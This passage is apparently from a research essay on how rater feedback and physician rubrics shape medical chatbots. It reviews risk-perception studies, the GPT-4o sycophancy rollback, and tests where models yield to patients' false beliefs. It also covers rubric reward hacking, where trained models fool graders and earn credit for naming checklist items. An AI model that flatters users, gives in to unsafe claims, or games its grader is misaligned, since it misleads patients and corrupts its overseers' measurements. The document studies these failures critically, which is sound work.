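The question developers ask raters could also matter. In the last study, participants tended to pick the author who warned as more competent but not as more pleasant, and the results for honesty were mixed. A developer who asks which answer is more expert may therefore collect different preferences from one who asks which answer people would rather receive.

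It isn't clear how far this applies to chatbots. These texts supposedly came from people describing their own company's products, and a seller who admits a danger risks losing sales. A chatbot loses no sale by mentioning a brain tumour, so readers have less reason to be impressed.

### Readier belief in bad news

People also find statements about hazards slightly easier to believe. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, took ten facts and worded each in two ways, one emphasising a hazard and the other a benefit. Boyer and Parren give an example from related research: 5% of heart attacks are lethal, or 95% are not. In the 2014 study, each participant saw one version of each fact, presented as a news excerpt, and rated how likely it was to be true from 1 to 7.

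Among 202 American volunteers, the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 people gave 4.59 and 4.16. The gap was larger among people who saw the world as more dangerous, but this association was very weak, so it is weak support for the idea that frightened users are much more credulous about warnings than other people.

Fessler and colleagues explain the bias by how much harm each of the two possible mistakes could do, which is similar to the reasoning behind the referral threshold. Ignoring a true warning could kill someone, while heeding a false one usually wastes some time and effort. They compare the bias to a smoke detector, which should be sensitive enough to go off occasionally for burnt toast.

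Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, similarly found that people trusted studies reporting a health risk more than studies reporting little risk. This may be reasonable, because a study can miss a risk if it is too small or too short.

Neither experiment measured approval, and a rater might believe a warning about aneurysms and still prefer the calm answer. But raters usually try to reward accuracy, and few can check medical facts. If "this could be a tumour" sounds a little truer to them than "this is almost certainly nothing", the alarming answer gains a small advantage. A gap of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is unlikely to outweigh a clear difference in quality, but it could decide a close comparison.

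Chatbots could also learn to sound alarming before people rate their answers, because language models first learn from internet text and may pick up some of its emphasis on danger. Fessler and colleagues had seven students classify 220 urban legends from the internet. The students identified a hazard in 78% of their ratings and a benefit in 24%. However, urban legends are a tiny and unusual part of internet text, and nobody has shown that they affect chatbots' medical answers.

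### How ten unlikely causes become a likely one

A list of dangers can mislead even when every item on it is accurate. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two are the same.

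The theory expresses the judged probability of a hypothesis $H$, compared with an alternative $A$, as

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)}$$

where $s$ is support, meaning how strong the evidence for a hypothesis seems to the person judging it. Breaking a hypothesis into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, generally raises its support. The names bring possibilities to mind that the person would otherwise have overlooked or given little weight.

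Suppose an answer about headaches lists ten serious causes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that the reader has at least one of them is at most 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.1%. It is slightly lower if someone can have two at once.

Suppose that, before seeing the list, the reader gives "something serious" a support of 1 and "something harmless" a support of 99. The judged risk is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, which is ten times the true maximum. If the reader then gives each named cause a support of 0.5, the total for serious causes rises to 5. The judged risk becomes 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%, about 48 times the true maximum. That is above the 3% threshold for urgent brain tumour investigation, so a reader who applied the threshold would now want a scan.

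These support values are invented, so the example shows how the error arises but not how big it is in practice. But an ordinary reader could make a large error. Someone who thinks "it's probably only a 1% chance" about each of the ten causes and adds them up gets 10%, which is a hundred times too high.

Unpacking can also lower a judged risk. Tversky and Koehler found that people judge a hypothesis less likely when its alternative is split into specific possibilities. The calibrated answer about headaches does this by naming stress, a cold, too little water and too many painkillers. If naming these four causes raises the support for harmless causes from 99 to 200, the judged risk in the example falls from 4.8% to 5/205, or 2.4%. A long answer that describes the harmless causes in detail could therefore be more reassuring than a short one that names only a tumour.

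The inflation is also weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 1,000 people with this headache have something serious should produce a smaller error than asking how likely this headache is to be serious.

The formula implies that a person's judgements of "serious" and "harmless" must add up to exactly 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues later reported experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. This is a reason not to use the formula for precise predictions, but it doesn't overturn the finding that unpacking a hypothesis tends to make it seem more likely.

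Support theory describes how people judge risk. It makes no prediction about ratings, but it suggests how a list of hazards could earn approval, by making the danger seem large enough to justify the list. A rater who has just read ten serious causes of headache may find urgent advice sensible and a calm answer careless. Raters who know how common each cause is should be harder to sway.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

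Length by itself can make an answer seem more credible, which makes it harder to show that people are responding to alarm. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations written by a language model, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanation.

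In the main experiment, 179 people saw model responses that varied in stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and in length of explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were 24 to 34 words. Responses with no explanation were about nine words in total.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. If this carries over to health, a 500-word answer about headaches would seem more trustworthy than a few lines, even if neither was alarming.

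People were also much less confident in answers worded as uncertain. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. So readers do use verbal signs of uncertainty, and a worried person may well take in a phrase like "very unlikely to be serious".

A chatbot that honestly admits doubt about a diagnosis may lose a rater's confidence. If it lists ten diseases instead, it can sound sure of every sentence, because each disease really can cause headaches. However, the participants judged whether answers were correct, not which ones they liked, and none of the questions were about their own health.

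Researchers could easily adapt the design to test alarm. They could replace the three levels of certainty with three levels of alarm, keep the three lengths, and ask people with a real symptom to rate the answers. This would separate the effect of alarm on the ratings from the effect of length.

### Do patients reward doctors who do more?

Patients have been rating medical care for much longer than people have been rating chatbots, and some of those ratings suggest that patients reward clinicians for taking action. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) analysed 47,695 video visits for colds and bronchitis. They excluded patients with other conditions that might call for antibiotics, so the drugs should rarely have been needed. Patients rated the clinician from one to five stars in the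 app straight after the visit, before they knew how the illness would turn out.

| What the patient received | Five stars | Fewer than five stars |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Another prescription only | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| No prescription | 92.4% | 7.6% |

After adjustment for factors such as diagnosis and visit length, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. Kambam and colleagues question whether the difference is meaningful, since nearly everyone gave five stars. The difference would matter more if a system learned from complaints, because patients who got no prescription were about three times as likely to give fewer than five stars as those who got an antibiotic.

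Even after the adjustment, the odds of a five-star rating were also about 1.6 times as high for bronchitis as for a cold. Kambam and colleagues suggest that patients may have felt validated by a more "severe" diagnosis. This is the closest the medical evidence comes to showing that people reward alarm, but it isn't very close, because bronchitis is a single explanation for symptoms the patient already has, while a worst-case answer lists diseases the reader almost certainly doesn't have.

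The link between antibiotics and patient satisfaction may not be causal, because doctors don't prescribe at random. Clinicians who prescribe freely may also be more agreeable, and patients who want a prescription may push for one and then reward the doctor who gives in. In a survey in Sri Lanka, *Point-prevalence survey of outpatient antibiotic prescription at a tertiary medical center*, patients who received antibiotics were more often satisfied, yet only 22% of them knew they had received one. Knowing they had been given an antibiotic therefore can't explain most of these patients' satisfaction, though they may have been pleased to get some kind of medicine.

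Expectations explain some of the effect. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covered patients with coughs in several countries, 95% of whom were satisfied. Going without an antibiotic lowered satisfaction only among those who had hoped for one.

Randomised trials give better evidence about cause, and they show that doing less can lower patients' satisfaction but doesn't always. Some compared an immediate antibiotic with a delayed prescription, which the patient uses only if symptoms don't improve, rather like reassurance with a safety net. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers three such comparisons. Satisfaction was similar in two of them (96% with a delayed prescription against 94% with an immediate one, and 93% against 96%) and clearly lower with the delay in the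 third (77% against 91%). *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* reports a trial of a different way to reduce prescribing, in which more patients were very satisfied in the intervention group (76.3% against 63.2%).

These studies suggest that some patients want recognition or treatment, such as an antibiotic. A chatbot could offer either without frightening them by mentioning a tumour. Raghunath and colleagues saw the same wish in their Indian participants, some of whom called the over-prescribing chatbot "smarter" or more empathetic, although the two chatbots differed only in their treatment advice.

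Warnings from a chatbot may lower patients' opinion of their doctor. In the hospital experiment behind *Directional AI Advice*, patients who were offered a chatbot that gave cautions about medicines received fewer prescriptions and more tests, and reported lower satisfaction with their visit. The survey estimates are imprecise, and only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. The survey asked about the visit, so it can't show whether patients liked the chatbot's cautious advice. They may have been unhappy about leaving without a prescription, or about the doctor disagreeing with what they had just read.

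### Would lay users differ from clinicians?

The only large set of ratings of medical chatbots that bears directly on alarm comes from Elhassan and colleagues. They found that refusals and advice to escalate explained almost none of clinicians' choices. This is only weak evidence against a general reward for alarm, because such advice was rare in the data.

Lay users could well be easier to impress with a list of dangers than clinicians are. A clinician knows that a brain tumour is rarely the cause of a week of mild headaches and can discount a paragraph about tumours. Most users can't, and the research on unpacking suggests they would overestimate the risk. They are also less able to tell when a calm answer has covered everything that matters.

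On the other hand, a lay user has to live with the fear. The 30-year-old with the headache may lie awake after reading about aneurysms, unlike a clinician who reads about them on a rating platform. People in Boyer and Parren's study didn't find the author who warned of danger more pleasant. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review of research on patients with coughs and colds, reports that patients who received information and reassurance tended to be highly satisfied.

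Whether lay people reward alarm may depend largely on whether they are paid raters or users. Paid raters usually compare two answers to someone else's question, so they see the contrast that made warnings look competent, and they don't have to worry about the risk themselves. Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down see one answer to their own question, and many of them hope to hear that they are fine. If people reward alarm at all, the effect is therefore more likely to appear in the paid comparisons than in the thumbs ratings.

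## Do ratings reward false comfort instead?

Ratings could just as easily teach chatbots to reassure people too much. Most people like an answer that agrees with them, calms them and sounds confident. A frightened user who reads "this is nothing, you can relax" feels better at once, and if they rate the answer, they will probably do so while they still feel relieved.

Waiting to collect ratings until the outcome is known wouldn't necessarily fix this. For patients who have a headache and problems with thinking, the highest published risk of a brain tumour is 7.2%, more than twice the level at which guidelines recommend urgent investigation. If a chatbot told 1,000 of these patients that nothing was wrong, it would be right about 928 and wrong about 72. If they all rated the answer once they knew, approvals would outnumber disapprovals by about 13 to 1, because each rating counts once, however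 badly the mistake ended.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example of ratings going wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the chatbot wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

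The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, more recent data, and a reward based on thumbs ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it believes they can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Its account does not compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

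OpenAI missed the problem because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI should have given little weight to the favourable results from the small user trial, because a test of whether users like a chatbot can't detect sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

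OpenAI reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot that tells a frightened person their fear is justified is also being sycophantic, but without comforting them.

### How strongly do people reward agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human preference data rewards agreement. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful. They then used the results to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

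The team then compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake, for each of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. So a good part of the 95% may be due to the bare corrections' lack of explanation. Raghunath and colleagues found something similar in Bangalore, where a sentence or two of explanation made people much keener on advice to rest.

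Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the answer that agreed with a misconception, they were failing to spot a convincing falsehood rather than enjoying being told they were right. A user who does hold the belief might reward agreement more.

Repeating a user's mistake became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when Sharma and colleagues instead picked the answer that the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

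Newer work suggests that the preference for agreement is even weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In the Anthropic dataset, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. Often the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

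Results varied widely between datasets around this average. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of high stakes also varied. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In the Anthropic data, where paid workers played the part of the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits the idea that people favour agreement more when they have something to lose than when they are paid to imagine the stakes, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

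If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn from appropriate agreement to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. It can learn to reward jargon in a similar way, because experts use it.

The best experimental evidence that sycophancy earns approval is about personal disputes rather than illness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

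Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher for quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. They also trusted it more, became surer that they had been right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Making the replies warmer and more human had no clear effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have been responding to the endorsement itself.

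But the experiments had no neutral condition, and the difference may partly reflect people's dislike of criticism. That makes the result harder to apply to health. A patient told to have a headache checked isn't being criticized, and so may have less reason to resent the unwelcome answer than someone told they were wrong to shout at their sister.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

Meta has directly tested the effect of training a chatbot on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so nearly every useful answer in ordinary traffic counts as a failure by this measure.

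The team then trained three versions of the chatbot using rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

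People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was still typing. Its tone also became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts ended their messages with a follow-up question only about half as often. Length barely changed, because the team had made sure that it had little effect on the reward model's scores. Rewarding approval therefore doesn't have to produce long answers if the developer checks for that in advance.

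This is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode because only one thing varied, and it suggests that feedback favours cheerful answers. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. But hearts are an unusual kind of approval, which people gave mostly in affectionate or personal conversations, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Few people would send a heart in reply to even good advice about a headache. The loss of follow-up questions may matter more for health, since a chatbot that doesn't ask whether the headaches are getting worse can be either too reassuring or too alarming.

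### Does doubt cost an answer approval?

False comfort would have another advantage if raters mark down uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had less confidence in answers worded as unsure. This suggests that raters might score "this is nothing" higher than "this is probably nothing", though confidence in an answer isn't the same as approval of it.

AI judges can reward overconfidence when told to grade for something else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that make a language model favour sycophantic answers when it is told to grade by them. Of the 50 values with the strongest effect, 76% led the judge to favour overconfidence. The team was looking for such values, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is.

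They also trained a small model on 20 of these values and on their opposites. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests after training on the values and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The cause is fairly clear from the grading instructions, which a language model wrote without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

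Clinicians seem to treat uncertainty differently. In the data Elhassan and colleagues analysed, clinicians rarely chose an answer they had scored lower for its handling of uncertainty, so there is no sign here that they penalise well-expressed doubt.

A penalty for doubt wouldn't favour comfort over alarm, because "go to hospital now" sounds as sure as "this is nothing". It would lower the ratings of calibrated answers, which have to describe a tumour as very unlikely without ruling it out.

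### Patients who push back

Real users often build a belief into their question. Monica Agrawal's team at Duke University collected 11,000 health conversations with chatbots and found many leading questions, such as requests for the right dose of a drug that may be wrong for the person's condition. Spivey's *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice* quotes Agrawal: "People like models that agree with them, so chatbots won't necessarily push back." In one conversation, a user asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions.

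*MedPRESS* measured how quickly chatbots give in to pressure. In each of its 600 scripted conversations, the user states an unsafe belief and then defends it in four more messages, citing personal experience, then friends and family, then something read online, and finally demanding agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of first replies agreed with the belief, rising to 58.5% after the first push and 75.7% after the last. Most were open models, many of them small. The best, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in 21.9% of its replies overall, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 66.1%.

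The models were most likely to give in when users with worrying symptoms resisted getting care, and least likely when users demanded medicines or other treatment. This is limited evidence for the false-comfort hypothesis, because the two groups of conversations covered different medical topics and every symptom case in the test needed care. With no healthy users insisting that they were gravely ill, users in the symptom cases could only push the chatbot towards too little care.

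In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of patient errors. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, and a simulated patient then insisted three times on a different diagnosis without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. When the patient insisted on diseases the researchers had invented, Gemma-3-27B accepted half of them and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted none.

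The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations even when patients expressed only mild doubt and didn't name a disease. These patients had given no hint of what they wanted to hear, so the models can't simply have been telling them that. The models seem to have treated doubt as evidence of a mistake. A chatbot that does this can drop a justified warning as easily as justified reassurance.

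Neither study shows that ratings caused the behaviour. Other training does affect it. When the patient proposed a closely related disease, MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original Gemma.

### When reassurance keeps the worry going

For some people, even accurate reassurance can do harm if they keep asking for it. In health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a person has a frightening doubt, seeks reassurance and feels better until the doubt returns. Because asking brought relief last time, the person asks again, and gets less practice at living with uncertainty. A chatbot can prolong this cycle because it is available at any hour and keeps answering however often the person asks.

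*Position* applies this idea to chatbots. It labels direct reassurance in answers to health worries as neutral instead of good, because reassurance can bring temporary relief but may hinder recovery. One of its test users has chest pain that had been evaluated as benign more than 20 times. Telling that person again that the pain is harmless would be accurate but would add almost nothing to what they already know. Offering help with the anxiety might do more good.

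Ratings are badly suited to detecting this harm. The user can rate the answer while feeling relieved, and when the doubt returns an hour later, they ask a new question instead of lowering the old rating. A chatbot could therefore keep getting good ratings from someone who is getting steadily worse.

The safety advice in a calibrated answer can also cause problems. *Position* warns that advice to watch for symptoms of an unlikely danger may encourage compulsive checking. A list of warning signs that protects most people with headaches could therefore lead others to check for those signs every hour, and a chatbot often won't know which kind of user it is talking to.

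The paper's own test is too small to settle much. Two people with current or past OCD wrote its 21 questions, and one of them labelled the answers from three chatbots. A second person labelled ten of the answers, and the two labellers agreed no better than chance on whether an answer reinforced "what if" thinking, which suggests this kind of alarm is hard to measure. *Position* cites better evidence that reactions differ, from earlier research on looking up symptoms online. People with high health anxiety tended to feel more anxious afterwards, while those with low health anxiety felt more relieved.

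Chatbots that remember their users might make the cycle worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people and weren't focused on health, so the study doesn't show whether a profile that mentions a fear of brain tumours would have the same effect.

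### The same headache, told two ways

"What people want to hear" can mean comfort or agreement, and the two come apart for someone who fears the worst. Suppose two people have the same headaches, which keep coming back and so call for a GP appointment. One writes, "I'm sure this is a brain tumour." The other writes, "I'm sure this is nothing, and I don't want to see a doctor." The right advice is the same for both, but the hypotheses predict different mistakes:

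| If ratings mainly reward | Advice to the person who fears a tumour | Advice to the person who wants to stay home |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Too urgent | Too urgent |
| Comfort | Not urgent enough | Not urgent enough |
| Agreement | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |

If ratings reward agreement, people who complain that chatbots are alarming and people who complain that they are complacent could both be right. A test that averaged the two users' answers might even show the correct level of urgency, although both answers were wrong.

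A single conversation can contain both mistakes when a chatbot exaggerates one danger and so helps the user ignore a greater one. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of an elderly man with leukaemia who became convinced through a chatbot that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Neither was true. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer.

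In one triage study, Gourabathina and colleagues found that emotional or anxious wording often led models to recommend unnecessary care. In another, ChatGPT Health tended to give less urgent advice when someone played the symptoms down. Together, these results fit the agreement row of the table, but the studies tested different models on different cases, and an emotional tone isn't the same as a stated belief. *Position* cites a closer match by Wong and colleagues, who asked AI search tools why something was safe or why it was dangerous. The tools retrieved sources that supported the assumption in the question.

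Manoranjan and colleagues simulated several patients, including an anxious one who had read about a disease online and one who avoided doctors for fear of a serious diagnosis. On average, models adopted the beliefs of each in between 12.6% and 21.9% of conversations. However, the researchers didn't give the anxious patient graver diseases or the avoidant one milder ones, so the result can't show whether the models became more alarming or more comforting.

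*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) has the design closest to the two-headaches test. Simulated patients described the same medical condition in different styles. Some were accurate, some sounded like hypochondriacs, and some played everything down. The correct urgency depended only on the condition. Seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters had to work out both the patient's style and the urgency. The larger models recognised the styles more reliably, but they didn't reliably give better advice as a result. They tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes, whereas ChatGPT Health drifted towards the middle. The models also judged urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read it.

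In a companion test about social conflicts, Samanta and colleagues found that the user's style affected how the models replied more than what they concluded. Users who admitted fault got more reassurance, and defensive users got more sympathy, while the final verdict may have changed little. Likewise, a chatbot could tell both headache sufferers to see a GP but alarm one and soothe the other. A test that recorded only how urgent the advice was would not show this difference.

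No published experiment seems to have asked the two kinds of user to rate the answers. Researchers could write three equally long replies to the example of recurring headaches, one alarming, one soothing and one calibrated, and show each person one at random. They could start from the realistic messages in *MedPRESS* and the other pressure tests. To vary the framing alone, they could follow *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which built 11,776 matched questions that frame medical treatments positively or negatively.

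Ratings from frightened users would be the most informative, because someone who writes "I'm sure this is a brain tumour" may believe it and still hope to be told otherwise. If such users prefer an alarming reply to a soothing one, they value agreement over comfort, and training on their ratings would make chatbots more frightening. If they prefer the soothing reply, training would teach chatbots to calm people who ought to see a doctor.

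## Do physicians' checklists avoid the problem?

Physicians' checklists have not avoided the problem so far. In the two most detailed published experiments, chatbots trained using medical checklists met more of the criteria but gave worse answers, partly because most of the points were for including things and few were for leaving them out.

Developers had a good reason to try checklists, or rubrics. When a model's score on a rubric rises, they can look up which criteria it has started to meet, whereas ratings don't record why people liked an answer.

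### What HealthBench rewards

The best-known medical rubrics are those of HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries and whose scores it now adjusts for length. Language models generated some of the test's 5,000 conversations, and others came from people trying to make chatbots fail. There are 48,562 grading criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The chatbot answers the user's last message, and another language model checks the answer against each criterion. When HealthBench launched in May 2025, the grader was GPT-4.1, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

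Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 |
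| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex technical explanation | −2 |

The sample answer meets the first four criteria and avoids the two faults, so it scores 22 out of 22. It would have scored the same even with a vivid paragraph on the seizures that very low blood sugar can cause, because nothing on the list takes points away for frightening her.

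Of the criteria in the whole test, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and only 8% communication, where a complaint about a rambling or alarming answer would most naturally belong. The guide also reports that physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.16, probably in part because their answers were shorter.

HealthBench can still penalise alarming answers if a physician thinks to include a criterion against them. Its most carefully checked part uses 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, and at least one of these criteria is that an answer should not be "overly alarmist".

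### What OpenAI's physicians look for

OpenAI's use of physician feedback extends well beyond HealthBench. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), the company reports that its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. It turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, which it describes mainly as a way to measure answers. It doesn't explain how far it also uses them as rewards in training.

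The company also had physicians write answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on every measure, including accuracy, communication and completeness. They also found that it was less likely to miss red flags or a needed referral, fail to ask for missing information, or overlook what care was available locally.

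OpenAI doesn't name over-warning as a failure. The closest phrase is "appropriately cautious", which could cover too much caution as well as too little. But the post's examples of what physicians catch are answers that miss context, sound too confident, are unclear about next steps, or should "more directly encourage someone to seek medical care". A model could fix nearly all of these by adding something, and none of them requires removing a warning.

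A short public post is a poor guide to hundreds of thousands of reviews, and physicians may well mark down needlessly alarming answers in practice. OpenAI hasn't published how often they do this, if at all.

### How a reminder to drink makes up for a missed emergency

The usual way to turn a checklist into a reward is additive aggregation, which means adding up the points:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

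Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that criterion, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Dividing by the total of the positive points gives a perfect answer a score of 1.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. An invented checklist gives 10 points for explaining when a feverish baby needs urgent care and 5 points each for explaining four easier things: how to keep the baby drinking, how to avoid overdressing the baby, how to take a temperature, and what causes fevers. A two-sentence answer with only the urgent-care advice scores 10/30, or 0.33, while a long answer that covers everything else scores 20/30, or 0.67. Any two of the easier items earn as many points as the urgent-care advice.

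Training adds to the problem because some checklist items are much easier to learn than others. Suppose the model gives the right urgent-care advice in 40% of its answers and mentions drinks in 20%. Mentioning drinks every time takes one stock sentence and raises the average reward by 0.8 × 5/30, or 0.13. Getting the urgent-care advice right 50% of the time takes better medical judgement and raises the average reward by only 0.1 × 10/30, or 0.03.

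*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which makes this argument, prints part of a real training checklist for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The checklist has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and describing whiplash as a common injury earns 7. An answer that omits the warning signs therefore loses about 4% of the total and can make up most of that loss by mentioning whiplash.

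The paper also tested the incentive directly, before training anything. It took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded the change in an additive reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
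| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |

The needless test and the missing advice changed the reward no more than simple rewording did, about a point, so neither made a real difference. But the reward clearly rose when an answer named a checklist item. If a headache checklist included brain tumours, an answer could earn points by mentioning them in passing, without saying how rare they are.

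### Fooling the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains for a long time on checklist-based rewards. They distinguished between a grader that gives an answer credit it hasn't earned and a checklist that rewards the wrong things even when the grader applies it correctly.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. The checklists came from RubricHub, a collection that software generates from reference answers, so physicians didn't write them. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one medical run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but didn't influence training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini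 agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, the team checked which criteria the training grader had newly given credit for. The exploitation rate is the share of these apparent gains, weighted by points, that all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine over the course of training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The rate also rose by about 25 points for larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

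The graders made ordinary mistakes. Some accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, such as giving a recommendation without the reason for it. Others gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a statement on roughly the right topic. The stronger grader made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

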